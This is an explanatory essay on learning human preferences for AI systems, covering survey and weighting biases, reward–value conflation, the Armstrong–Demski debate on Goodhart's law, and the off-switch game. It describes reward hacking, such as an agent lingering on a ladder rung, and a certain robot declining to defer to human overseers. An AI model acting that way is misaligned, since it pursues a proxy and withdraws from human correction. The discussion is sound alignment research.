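The amount people say they would pay for a good may also barely depend on how much of it they would get. In a well-known study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to keep 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were almost the same, so the implied value of each bird was about a hundred times higher in the smallest group than in the largest. An AI that calculated a value per bird from the 2,000-bird answers and multiplied it by 200,000 would greatly overstate what people say they would pay to save that many.

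Economists disagree about how typical this is. Richard Carson, a defender of such surveys, has pointed to many in which people offered to pay more for a larger benefit. Respondents may also have reasonably seen all three losses as minor, since even 200,000 birds were a small share of the total population.

Weights have a related problem. In the sum above, each weight applies to the whole distance from the worst level to the best, so it has to grow when that distance does. Suppose the woman comparing jobs gives equal weights to pay and to a commute that ranges from 10 to 60 minutes. If the best-paid job pays 10,000 euros more than the worst-paid, equal weights make 50 minutes worth 10,000 euros, or 200 euros a minute. If a better-paid job then comes up and the difference in pay grows to 20,000 euros, equal weights make a minute worth 400 euros. To keep it at 200, she would have to give pay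 twice the weight of the commute.

The difference can change her decision. Suppose a new job pays 5,000 euros more than her present one but adds 20 minutes to her commute. At 200 euros a minute, the extra time offsets 4,000 euros of the raise, so she should take the job. At 400 euros a minute, it would offset 8,000 euros, which is more than the raise, so she should refuse.

von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, varied the ranges and found that people adjusted their weights by less than the theory requires. This was true of both methods they tested, and the shortfall was larger when people stated the ratio of the weights directly than when a regression procedure produced them. They measured the adjustment with an index that is 0 if people don't adjust at all and 1 if they adjust fully. Monat (2009), in *The benefits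 of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives their results as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. If the woman moved the ratio of her weights only a third of the way from 1 to 2, a minute would be worth 300 euros, and she would still wrongly refuse the job.

How people are asked matters a great deal here. Fischer (1995) tested three methods in two experiments. Monat reports that the index was 0.12 for direct ratings of importance, 0.62 for swing weights, and between 0.63 and 0.78 for methods that have people trade attributes off explicitly. Fischer argues that the more a task makes people compare a change in one attribute with a change in another, the more they take the range into account.

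Even an index of 0.62 can be too low. In Monat's example, a buyer is choosing among cars that cost $16,100, $16,000 and $15,900. She gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. Each attribute is then rescaled to run from 0 to 10, so a difference of $200 covers the entire price scale.

| Adjustment of the weights | Accord ($16,100) | Saturn ($16,000) | Cavalier ($15,900) |
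|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 4.1 | **7.0** |
| Partial (index of 0.62) | 4.9 | 3.5 | **5.1** |
| Full | **8.2** | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The Accord is the best of the three on everything except price, but it wins only if the buyer lowers the weight on price to less than half of the total. At an index of 0.62, the weight on price is still 0.507, so the Cavalier narrowly wins. Monat would instead set the ends of each scale from the buyer's experience, for instance at the highest and lowest prices she can imagine paying, so that her ordinary sense of importance fits the scale. He adds that insufficient adjustment often leaves the decision unchanged. The risk of a wrong choice is greatest when the options are close together on an attribute with a high weight.

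But people may not be making a mistake. In *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) suggested from two experiments that people have plausible ranges in mind when they judge importance, and are unwilling to change their weights because of a spurious change in the options. Monat also describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron, who found sensitivity to the range only in the one that used arbitrary scales participants could not relate to anything they knew.

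If this is right, a weight of 50% may be an accurate answer about pay and commuting in general, and the error is in applying it to a particular list of jobs. An AI could correct for this by finding out which range she had in mind, but not by asking her the original question again.

### Splitting an attribute

The amount of detail in a question can also affect the weights people give. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives, described with three, four, five or six attributes in total. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. The effect appeared with several weighting methods, though it was somewhat weaker when the weights came from judgements of whole options.

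Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, model this as anchoring. People start by dividing the weight equally among the items, then adjust towards what they really think, but not far enough. Suppose the woman who needs a home would, on reflection, give quiet 20% of the weight, and company and cost 40% each. If she starts from an equal split and moves halfway to these weights, quiet gets about 27%. If the questionnaire replaces quiet with traffic noise, noisy neighbours and aircraft noise, each of the five items starts at 20%, so quiet starts at 60% in total and ends at 40%. Someone who knew that she always moves halfway could calculate the weights she would give on reflection exactly from her answers.

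Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that earlier experiments inferred a bias in individuals from averages over large groups. Such averages don't describe individual behaviour, and they tend towards equal weights. In a later experiment, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, splitting an attribute could either raise or lower its weight. The proposed explanation is that answers mostly reflect how people rank the attributes and only partly how strong their preferences are. A correction based on the average person could therefore make some individuals' weights worse. Whether an AI could learn better corrections, for example from people's repeated revisions of their own answers, is a question about bias models.

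### Mistaking means for ends

People can make similar errors in the comparisons used to train AI systems. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, warns that the quality of raters' labels may decline over a long session, and that the same rater may answer differently depending on mood, earlier examples or the framing of the question. Some of this variation is random, but fatigue can also push answers in a consistent direction. The chapter gives the example of doctors, whose prescribing changes systematically over the day as they tire.

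Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study an error that arises even when people choose sensibly. In their opening example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, but she may dislike vegetables and eat them only for her health. In that case, a helpful assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but one that has learned only that vegetables score highly will serve more vegetables.

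The same ambiguity arises when people compare short clips of an AI's behaviour. A sensible rater considers both what happens in a clip and where it leaves the AI. Marklund and colleagues model this by scoring a clip as the sum of the rewards r received along the way plus V\*, the value of the final state. V\* is the reward expected from that state onwards under the best policy, measured relative to that policy's long-run average. They assume noisy rationality, meaning that the rater is more likely to choose the clip with the higher score. The standard method of learning from such choices leaves out V\*, so it attributes the rater's approval of a promising position to a reward for being in that position.

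They call the result conflation. A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from its units and zero point, it equals (1 − β)r + βV\*, where 0 < β ≤ 1.

Their main example has three states. The AI spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to move on, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state, the means, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or go on to the goal, which has a large reward M and leads straight back to the common state.

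Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1 in 100. An AI that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state for each visit to the goal, so it earns 99 points per 102 steps, or 0.97 a step. Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1. Under the proxy, staying in that state forever earns 5 a step, while always moving on earns only 1.03. An AI that maximizes the proxy therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 a step, the lowest any policy can get.

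Very little conflation is enough to cause this. The intermediate state is almost as valuable as the goal, because the AI has finished the hard part of the journey by the time it gets there. If the common state has a value of 0, the intermediate state has a value of about 97 and the goal about 99. A proxy with only 3% of value mixed into it (β = 0.03) gives the intermediate state a score of 1.9, compared with about 1.0 per step for the circuit.

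The first theorem generalizes this within the example. For any positive lower bound on the degree of conflation, however small, every policy that is optimal for the proxy earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

A second theorem covers the standard method when raters compare single steps from the same starting state and the comparisons link all the states together. With unlimited data, the learned reward function then equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation. In the three-state example, the AI again gets −1 a step as long as M exceeds a modest threshold, about 1.01 when ε is 1 in 100. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

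Marklund and colleagues expect trouble in environments where highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and the AI can easily linger in a promising but unrewarding state. In one real case, published in 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an AI to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge using a learned reward function. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the AI climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

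This is some evidence that the mechanism operates outside the three-state example, but not that it is common or severe. The first theorem covers only that example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold in real settings.

One possible remedy is a more accurate model of how people choose. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a method that includes V\* in the score of each clip and learns both the reward and the value function from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues caution that separating the two perfectly may be too difficult, and in their example a small error in the separation is enough to do harm. General theorems on inferring preferences from biased behaviour also bear on how well any such remedy can work.

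Combining candidate reward functions helps if at least one of them avoids the error. Suppose the AI in the numerical example has two candidates, the true reward function and the proxy that gives the intermediate state 5. An AI that judges each policy by the lower of its average rewards under the two candidates goes round the circuit. An AI that averages the candidates does too, unless it gives the proxy a probability above about 33%. As with the colliding trains, neither rule helps if every candidate shares the error, which may happen if the AI learned them all with the standard method.

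### Noise and bias under the two rules

The students' occasional reversals in the unexpected direction look like random slips. The expected reversals, the insensitivity to ranges and the conflation of means and ends are systematic errors, which push the answers in a predictable direction.

More data averages out only the random errors in people's answers. Suppose a minute of commuting is really worth 200 euros to someone, and her answers vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 100. After 100 independent answers, the standard error of their mean is 10. If the wording of the question also adds 100 euros to every answer, the AI's estimate will be around 300, still with a standard error of 10, so the extra data will mainly have made the AI more confident in a wrong number.

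Random error distorts a minimum more than an average, because errors in different directions partly cancel in an average, while a minimum picks the candidate with the most unfavourable error. If ten candidates score an option with independent, normally distributed errors around the true score, the lowest score is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too low. With a hundred candidates, it is about 2.5 too low. The minimum rule therefore penalises options that people find hard to judge, even when those options are good. The penalty shrinks if more data reduces the errors, but grows if the AI adds equally noisy candidates.

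The effect of a systematic error depends on whether all the candidates share it. If wide pay ranges have pushed every candidate to around 400 euros a minute when the truth is 200, averaging and the minimum rule both reject the job with the longer commute and 5,000 euros more pay. If the AI has asked in different ways, it may have one candidate at 200 and another at 400. The new job is then worth 1,000 euros more than her present job under the first candidate and 3,000 euros less under the second. Averaging accepts the new job if the second candidate has a probability below 25%. The minimum rule, with her present job as the zero point, rejects it whatever the probabilities are.

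The better rule depends on which method of asking was misleading. If 200 is correct, the minimum rule costs her 1,000 euros. If 400 is correct and the AI gave it a probability of only 20%, averaging costs her 3,000 euros. In either case, asking in several ways is more useful than repeating one question, because some candidate is then more likely to be close to the truth.

### Equal weights

If people's weights are this unreliable, it may be better not to rely on fine distinctions between them. Robyn Dawes made the classic case in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He reviewed attempts to predict outcomes such as students' later grades from several measures. Putting the measures on a common scale, making each point in the right direction, and adding them up generally predicted outcomes better than expert judges did. On new cases, this simple sum often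 did as well as or better than weights fitted by regression, because fitted weights also pick up noise in the sample they were fitted to. Dawes thought that people are good at knowing what matters and in which direction, but much worse at combining that information.

This supports using people's answers mainly to decide what belongs in a utility function, and being sceptical of precise weights such as 37% for quiet. But equal weights also imply a tradeoff, and whoever sets the scales determines it. With equal weights on commute and pay, the implied price of a minute was 200 or 400 euros, depending on the range.

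Dawes's evidence also concerns prediction, where the measures often rise and fall together, so many sets of weights rank the cases similarly. An AI that optimises has usually already made the improvements that require no sacrifice, so it can gain more of one good only by giving up some of another. Suppose again that people value two goods at 2a + b, but the AI weights them equally. If the limit is a² + b² ≤ 100, the AI produces about 7.1 of each, which gives people 21.2 out of a possible 22.4. If the limit is a + b ≤ 10, the AI scores every way of dividing the 10 units the same, and people may get anything from 10 to 20.

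## Averaging the candidates by probability

When an AI follows the averaging rule, any caution it shows comes only from the candidates and their probabilities. Stuart Armstrong argued in a series of posts that this can be enough, and that averaging looks vulnerable to Goodhart's law mainly because people leave things they already know out of the calculation. *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) makes the case with a model.

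### A cautious average

The model has 1,005 variables that people might care about. They all start at zero and can't go below it. The AI knows five that people do care about. It also knows that people care about exactly 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and spending x on a variable raises it to √x. Some of the 1,000 uncertain variables are "stiff", meaning they need 40 times the investment to reach the same value.

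Armstrong tries three goals. The first, the average of the five known variables, produces the familiar Goodhart failure. The AI spends 200 on each of them, which brings each to about 14, and leaves everything else at zero.

The second goal is the average of all 105 variables that people care about. Each possible set of 100 is now a candidate, and the AI maximises the expected score over all of them. With 40 stiff variables, its best plan brings the known variables to about 8.3, the unknown ones that are easy to raise to 0.83, and the stiff ones to 0.02. This is an improvement, but some of the stiff variables are very likely to matter, and people may not be able to do without them.

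The third goal builds this in by making the score the lowest of the 105 variables. The AI still averages over the candidates. The minimum is part of each candidate and represents how badly people need every good on their list. Suppose the AI raises the stiff variables to a level b and all the others to a higher level a. The score is b if people care about at least one stiff variable, and a otherwise. If p is the probability that they do, the expected score is (1 − p)a + pb.

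Each stiff variable has a one in ten chance of mattering, so the chance that none of the 40 matters is about 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%, and p is about 98.5%. (The exact figure is 98.6%, because exactly 100 variables matter and the draws aren't quite independent.) An AI that ignored the stiff variables could bring the rest to 1.02, but its expected score would be below 0.02. Bringing all 1,005 variables to the same level guarantees it a score of 0.62. The minimum rule would choose the same plan, because an option's lowest score under any candidate is the lowest of the 1,005 variables.

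Armstrong describes a gradual shift: the AI mostly neglects the stiff variables when there are few of them and treats all variables alike by the time there are 40. With the costs he states, the shift should come sooner. Equal levels are best once p/(1 − p) is at least 40 times the ratio of stiff variables to other variables. With a single stiff variable, the left side is 0.11 and the right side is 0.04, so the AI already protects it. A shift that ends at around 40 fits stiff variables that cost 1,600 times as much, as they would if the same spending yielded a fortieth of the value. The AI ends up acting on the minimum with either cost.

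But the designer has already given this AI a complete list of variables and told it how many of them matter and that people want more of each. Armstrong accepts that drawing up the list is a challenge, and he adds the case of a variable that people might want either high or low. A soft minimum would also work instead of the strict one, and would allow less conservative tradeoffs.

*All I know is Goodhart* (2019), also by Armstrong, is about an AI that knows only its proxy V and the fact that Goodhart's law exists. The true utility is V + W, where W is the error. If every error is exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel in the average, and the AI maximises V as if it were the true utility.

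But people who worry about Goodhart's law hold a stronger belief, that maximising the proxy V would leave them worse off than some default policy. In Armstrong's example, a nail factory's proxy counts straight pieces of metal. The true utility might be the number of real nails. The opposite error would make the true utility twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody wants. If the default policy scores 1 on the proxy and the policy that maximises the proxy scores 10, then the error W must fall by more than 9 from the first policy to the second. This condition rules out more errors in one direction than in the other, so they no longer cancel, and the AI stops maximising V alone.

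A commenter pointed out that this could easily fail. The restriction covers one policy and, unless W has some structure, implies almost nothing about others. The AI could avoid the policy that scores 10 and choose an unrelated one that scores 9.9 and is just as harmful. Armstrong agreed that a single bit of information can't help much. Together, the two models suggest that the caution of an AI that averages depends mostly on how much knowledge people manage to give it.

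### Agreeing to the gamble in advance

Some behaviour that looks like a Goodhart failure may not be one. Armstrong describes a robot that goes to the left square and stays there because the left candidate has a probability of 50.1%. He thinks this is optimal, although the robot seems to neglect the right square for no good reason, and he thinks even an agent that cares only about the right square should agree.

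Suppose that, before anyone knows the probabilities, someone asks that agent how the robot should act. The agent knows only that the robot will be unsure between the right square and one other goal, that the robot can't serve both at once, and that the agent's own goal is as likely to be the more probable one as the less probable one. If the robot pursues the more probable goal, the agent can expect half a point per turn. If the robot keeps walking back and forth between the two squares, it spends every second turn in the neutral square, and the agent gets a quarter of a point per turn. Staying longer at each square raises this towards half a point but never above it. The agent should therefore prefer that the robot pursue the more probable goal, and will object only if it later learns that its own goal is the less probable one.

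This defence doesn't favour the more probable candidate in particular. As Armstrong notes, the agent would do just as well if the robot always pursued the less probable goal, or picked one at random. The defence also doesn't apply if the true function tends to get a low probability, for instance because the AI's learning method penalises complexity. The agent would then know in advance that the odds were against it.

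The defence also depends on linear scores. Suppose again that the AI divides 10 units of effort between quiet and company, and that the woman's real utility is the square root of the effort spent on company. A gamble that puts all the effort into one or the other gives her an even chance of √10 or nothing, which is worth 1.58 on average. An equal split gives her √5, or 2.24, for certain, so she would turn the gamble down in advance. The agreement holds when utility is linear, but people's utility rarely is.

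Averaging can also find compromises that an AI would miss if it optimised only the most probable candidate. Armstrong adds two squares to the robot's world. One gives 0.7 per turn under the left candidate and 0.5 under the right one, and the other gives the reverse. An averaging robot goes to the first, which earns an average of 0.60. A robot that considered only the most probable candidate would stay on the pure left square, which earns an average of 0.501.

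The problem is worse when a square has a negative score under one candidate. If a square gives 1.5 under the left candidate and −0.1 under the right one, its average is 0.7, and the robot goes there despite the negative score. An agent that cared only about the right candidate would still accept this gamble, since an even chance of 1.5 or −0.1 is worth 0.7.

The AI may also neglect the true function because it is hard to satisfy. Suppose a point takes two units of effort to gain under the true function and one unit under a rival. The AI will then pursue the rival unless the true function has a probability above two thirds. With many candidates, some will happen to be easy to satisfy, and the AI will concentrate on those that are both easy and not too improbable. Armstrong compares this to the winner's curse in auctions. Range normalisation would lower the threshold in the two-function example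 to one half.

He ends with four conditions under which people shouldn't be unduly afraid of Goodhart effects:

- The AI averages over the candidates and doesn't simply optimise the most probable one.
- An ideal function is among the candidates, and nothing lowers its probability unfairly.
- The designers have normalised the candidates.
- If the ideal function has diminishing returns, the learning process explicitly includes that fact.

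Armstrong thinks the second condition is the hardest to ensure. The fourth may be nearly as hard. A reviewer who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter thought it especially hard to predict how the returns would diminish, and worried that limited resources would usually put the candidates in conflict. Armstrong replied that limited resources still allow mutual gains, as they do in most of the economy. He thinks the real problem is antagonistic goals, such as creating as many flourishing lives as possible and minimising suffering above all else.

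### Whether a mixture is any safer

Armstrong's *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019) went further, claiming that no Goodhart problem remains once we account properly for all our uncertainty. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, replied two months later in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He had earlier written that Bayesian reasoning defeats at least the regressional variant, in which the winning option's score tends to exceed its true value, but in his reply he withdrew that claim too.

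Demski begins with the intuition that an average of slightly wrong utility functions is itself a slightly wrong utility function, and so is dangerous to optimise. The average may be closer to the truth and so withstand more optimisation, but he sees no reason to think it wouldn't eventually break down about as badly.

If the average is within ε of the true function for every possible outcome, optimisation can't do much harm. The chosen outcome's true score is at most ε below its average score. That average score is at least as high as the truly best outcome's, which is at most ε below the best outcome's true score. The total loss is therefore at most 2ε, however powerful the AI is. The danger, and Demski's worry, comes from outcomes for which the average is far off, as with the colliding trains, whether because the candidates err together or because one error is large enough to dominate.

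Averaging gives the AI some reason to hedge, but Demski considers it weak, because the AI will still do something that is terrible under one candidate for a moderate gain under many others. His example is an AI that gives equal probability to two goals, making paperclips and making staples. It might invent a hybrid that counts as both, but each hybrid has to contain the essential parts of both objects and may need more material. If it needs more than twice the material of a paperclip, the AI gets a higher average by making only paperclips or only staples and ignoring the other goal.

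A commenter thought that hedging works better when the uncertainty is about causes. Suppose several measures track what people want, and the AI doesn't know which of them cause it and which merely accompany it. Acting on the real cause tends to raise all the measures, while faking one measure raises only that one, so averaging would favour acting on the real cause. Demski replied that this needs a further assumption about how the measures are related, and the commenter agreed that they differed over this assumption.

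### Calibration

Second, Demski thinks an AI can largely overcome the regressional variant if its estimates are calibrated, meaning that nobody could improve them by systematically raising or lowering all the estimates of a given size. For example, suppose that options with an estimated value above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner lowers its estimates for those options, and the options it then ranks highest have estimates of around 0.989.

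A commenter asked why overestimates matter if the option with the highest estimate is still the best one. It may not be the best one, as in the example, where the correction changes the ranking. Even when the ranking stays the same, overestimates can distort earlier decisions. An AI might give up too much to keep a group of options available because it overrates all of them.

Bayesian updating guarantees calibration only if the AI's starting assumptions are right. Suppose the AI's candidates value a minute of commuting at between 350 and 450 euros a year, and the true figure is 200. Evidence can move probability towards 350 but can never bring the AI's estimate to 200, so its job advice will keep erring in the same direction. Demski prefers methods that correct observed errors even when no candidate is true. These needn't be Bayesian, because a rule such as "mark down all estimates above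 0.99" is hard to write as a claim about what people value. But because such methods learn from past errors, they offer little protection against kinds of extreme options that the AI has rarely encountered.

In 2023, a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers to the field, examined both sides of this argument. The *AISC team report* assumes that the AI sees a proxy score for each action, equal to the true value plus an error that averages zero. An AI with ideal beliefs about the errors avoids the regressional effect by choosing the action with the highest expected true value given its score.

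The action with the highest expected true value can be far from the one with the highest score. In one of the team's examples, the errors vary much more widely for some actions than for others, and the AI can't tell which actions these are. As the score rises, the expected true value rises and then falls back towards the average for all actions, because an extremely high score is more likely to come from an action with a large error than from a very good one. The best choice is therefore an action with a moderately high score. When the team used a distribution of errors with three separate peaks, the expected true value rose and fell several times.

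In practice, the AI has only an estimate of the ideal beliefs, so the expected value it calculates is another proxy subject to Goodhart's law. Suppose true values are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A careful plan has a proxy score of 3 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its expected true value is 2.4. A speculative plan has a score of 4 and an error with a standard deviation of 1, so its expected true value is 2. If the AI wrongly assumes an error of 0.5 for both, it expects 3.2 from the speculative plan and chooses it.

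The AI could put a probability distribution on its own beliefs about errors, but it would have to estimate that distribution too. The team doubts that further levels help, since the first should already contain everything the AI knows. They still hope that reasoning about errors narrows the remaining gap. In the example, an AI that ignored errors would also have picked the speculative plan, but it would have expected a value of 4.

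### What if no candidate is true?

Armstrong agrees that his approach needs realizability, and he tries to secure it by definition. In his research programme, a person's utility function is defined as whatever a specified process constructs from observations of her and "normative assumptions" about how those observations bear on her values. The correct function is then on the list, provided the list includes everything the process might produce.

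Demski thinks it is more robust to assume from the start that no candidate is exactly right, because an AI may not be able to handle a large enough list in practice and people don't quite have utility functions. He says he may not have fully absorbed Armstrong's idea. A drawback of that idea is that it moves the risk of error from the list to the process that constructs the function. If the normative assumptions are wrong, the function will be on the list but may still not describe what she wants.

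They also disagree about complexity. Demski argues that an AI is a small part of the world and can't contain a complete model of it, so its probabilities will always leave things out. Armstrong replies that the AI doesn't need to foresee every problem, as long as its account of what people want lets it recognise a problem if one arises.

Another participant in the discussion suggested a weaker requirement than realizability. The true function needn't be on the list if every plan it would veto would also be vetoed by some candidate on the list. Demski thought this might be worth formalising. The requirement suits a cautious rule better than averaging, because a veto under one candidate stops an AI that follows the minimum rule with a suitable zero point, but small gains under the other candidates can outweigh the veto in an average.

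### How much probability a candidate needs

Demski argues that inexact probabilities may lead an AI with a broad list to do badly, even if the true function gets a fair share of the probability. A candidate's probability, he says, sets the rate at which the AI trades it off against the others, but doesn't reserve it a share of the results. Unless the true function has a probability above one half, the AI may ignore it entirely.

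To see why, suppose that every candidate scores the options from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and that the true function has probability w. The truly best option averages at least w, even if it scores 0 under all the other candidates. An option that scores 0 under the true function averages at most 1 − w, so the AI never picks one if w is above one half. It can pick one if w is below one half. With w at 40%, for example, an option that scores 0 under the true function and 1 under every other candidate averages 0.6, while the truly best option might average only 0.4.

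The same reasoning sets a minimum on how well the AI's choice scores under the true function. An option with a true score of t has an average of at most wt + (1 − w). The AI picks it only if its average is at least w, so t must be at least 2 − 1/w. This minimum is 0.33 when w is 60%, 0.67 when w is 75%, and 0.89 when w is 90%.

These are worst cases, in which the other candidates all agree with each other and oppose the true function. Armstrong replied that the threshold of one half applies only if true utility is roughly linear in resources. If people's utility drops steeply when they lose some key good, the AI has a much stronger reason to protect that good.

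Suppose that losing the key good would lower the true score by d, and that protecting it would lower the average score under the other candidates by c. An averaging AI protects the good if wd > (1 − w)c, or equivalently if w > c/(c + d). If c and d are both 1, the threshold for w is one half. But if losing the good would remove 90% of the true score and protecting it would lower the average score under the other candidates by only 5%, the threshold is 5.3%.

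So a steep loss helps most when preventing it sacrifices little under the other candidates. If saving the key good meant losing everything under them, the threshold in this example would be about 53%, slightly worse than before. Giving the true function larger numbers would also lower the threshold, but range normalisation, which Armstrong's third condition allows, would undo that.

Demski accepted that some further assumption is necessary, but he didn't want it to be about resources. He suggested looking at how the AI learns its candidates. Candidates with substantial probability all have to fit the same data about the same person, so they should agree on many things, and it should be hard to satisfy most of them while completely failing one. He added that this argument didn't seem quite strong enough. It is weakest for outcomes unlike any in the data, because fitting the data does the least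 to make the candidates agree about those.

### Opponents

The list of variables and the shape of the candidates matter less if an agent is trying to exploit them. A commenter on the 2018 post asked how the model of 1,005 variables deals with agents who notice where the AI is investing and divert the gains to themselves. The reply was that it doesn't really deal with them. Manheim and Garrabrant classify such cases as adversarial.

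Demski thinks that overcoming this variant requires randomisation, since a predictable player is easier to exploit. Quantilizers, for example, choose at random among the top actions. He likes that, with quantilizers, more certainty about the utility function justifies more optimisation. He suspects the same should hold for averaging, and that writing down one's uncertainty doesn't make unlimited optimisation safe.

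The opponent could be a process within the AI's own search rather than another person or company. An AI with a very rich set of candidates and models of the world may search through processes that pursue their own goals, and one of those could influence the result. Demski also describes any guarantee that must hold in every case in terms of an opponent, because finding the worst case is like playing against someone who picks it. People who want such a guarantee may have to accept a lower average. This doesn't refute averaging, since game theory is compatible with Bayesian reasoning, but it does mean that the AI needs to model more than the candidates and their probabilities.

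### When the AI should ask first

So far, the AI has had to act without learning more about the true function. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented on Armstrong's 2019 post that this is a special case. If the AI can still learn, he wrote, gathering information is almost always better than optimising either the most probable candidate or the average. Armstrong agreed that treating an unfinished learning process as finished will go wrong.

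The averaging rule itself gives the AI a reason to ask the woman what she prefers. In the original choice between the cottage and the flat, an AI that acts without asking takes the cottage and expects a score of 0.501. If it first asks whether she cares more about quiet or company, and she answers correctly, it can expect 1, so asking is worth up to 0.499. If the AI were already 99% sure that she cares more about quiet, asking would be worth only 0.01. If the cottage were best under both candidates, asking would be worth nothing, however unsure the AI was.

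In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) analyse this choice when people make mistakes, building on the off-switch game, a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In the game, a robot has a plan that may improve on the status quo. It can carry out the plan, do nothing, or defer to a human, who either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot wants whatever the human wants and has learned about her preferences from her earlier choices.

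Suppose the robot's estimate of how much better the plan is has a mean of m and a standard deviation of s, and that the human judges each option with a random error whose standard deviation is σ. Let t be the square root of s² + 2σ². Relative to the status quo, acting at once is then worth m, and deferring is worth

mΦ(m/t) + (s²/t)φ(m/t),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. With m equal to 1, the formula gives these values:

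| Robot's uncertainty (s) | Human's error (σ) | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | **1.40** |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | **1.26** |
| 2 | 3 | **1** | 0.92 |
| 0 | 1 | **1** | 0.76 |

If the human makes no errors and the robot is uncertain, deferring is always the best choice. If she makes errors, the robot defers only when it is uncertain enough for her judgement to be worth having. A robot with no uncertainty never defers to a human who makes errors, because it believes she could only stop it from doing the right thing.

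The researchers also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. The robot never deferred when it kept only a single best estimate of what it had learned. It sometimes deferred when it used any of three methods that tracked uncertainty, and the differences between those methods were small. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that it is better to be approximately Bayesian than to ignore uncertainty. An averaging AI could ignore its uncertainty if it had nothing more to learn, but otherwise it needs that uncertainty to decide whether to ask. The simulations don't address Demski's main worry, because the researchers drew the human's utilities from the same kind of distribution that the robot assumed.

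If each message also carries a penalty, a robot without uncertainty won't defer even to a human who never makes errors, and an uncertain robot will defer only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty. Benavoli and colleagues infer that people who value their role as supervisors shouldn't penalise the AI for contacting them. But people's time is limited, and an AI that gave no weight to the time its questions take would ask about everything.

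Their other argument concerns people who can't compare two options. Suppose the woman has separate utilities for quiet and company, with no settled weight between them. If the AI makes her choose between the cottage and the flat, she may use whatever weight comes to mind and pick the cottage one day and the flat the next. This looks like error to the AI, although she would consistently pick any home that was better in both respects. An AI with no uncertainty would then conclude she is unreliable and stop deferring to her.

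Benavoli and colleagues would let people answer that two options are incomparable, and have the AI learn several utilities for one person. With this change, no alternative is better in every respect than deferring to someone who makes no errors. This result is weaker than the earlier one because options that are better in some respects and worse in others remain unranked, and the theory doesn't specify what the AI should do about them. An averaging AI would rank them by deciding how much weight to give, say, quiet against company, which the person declined to do. Developers often train language models on comparisons that force a choice, so the researchers think the problem begins with data collection.

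### When questions stop helping

One participant in the discussion of Demski's essay thought that having the AI ask questions could address most of Demski's concerns. On this view, the AI starts with a list of candidate functions broad enough to include the true one. It asks questions to narrow the list until the remaining candidates all lead to the same actions or it can't distinguish between them by asking more. If the candidates lead to different actions in an unusual situation later, it asks more questions. Asking about a plan is valuable if even one plausible candidate gives that plan a terrible score.

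Demski agreed that uncertainty would lead an AI to investigate, but only up to a point. Learning ever finer details of what people want can't justify every method, such as taking a person apart atom by atom. Some candidates will also predict the same answers to every question the AI can ask. If this were true of the two accounts of the woman's preferences, questions would not help the AI choose between them, even though they recommend different homes. The AI would choose the cottage because of its 50.1% probability. A far more powerful AI would likewise use all its power to maximize the average of whatever candidates remained.

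The commenter expected this to go well anyway, because the plan with the highest average would probably be a familiar one, and familiar plans are good under many different readings of the evidence. Demski thought this described moderately capable systems better than very powerful ones. Unusual plans far outnumber familiar ones, and the candidates' scores for them vary more, so a thorough search is likely to find an unusual plan with a higher average.

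Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the best familiar plan averages 0.90, while a million unusual plans have normally distributed averages with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.09. The best of the million will average close to 0.94. A plan with that average may score 0 under a candidate with a probability of 5%, if it scores about 0.99 under the rest. The AI has included that 0 in the average, but the high scores under the other candidates outweigh it.

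The commenter replied that a well-calibrated AI would distrust high scores for unfamiliar plans and would need a lot of evidence before accepting them. The commenter added that before carrying out a surprising plan, an intelligent AI could try to construct a new candidate that fits all the evidence so far and under which the plan is a disaster. Demski agreed that scores for unfamiliar plans deserve less trust, but he had in mind a different kind of calibration, which corrects errors the AI has already seen. He also wanted an argument that a system would have the right property.

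The commenter was inclined to say that an AI that really had learned everything it could should maximise expected utility. He also considered helping the human overseers become better at judging plans, or forbidding any plan with at least a 5% chance of falling below some threshold of utility, though he disliked having to pick both numbers arbitrarily. Demski thought that the case for maximising the average was unclear and ought to be clear before anyone relied on it, but he didn't claim that the approach was wrong. He also pointed out that decision theory doesn't force the AI to sacrifice one candidate for the others. For example, if it maximised a weighted product of the candidates' scores, it would never accept a score of zero under any of them while an alternative existed.

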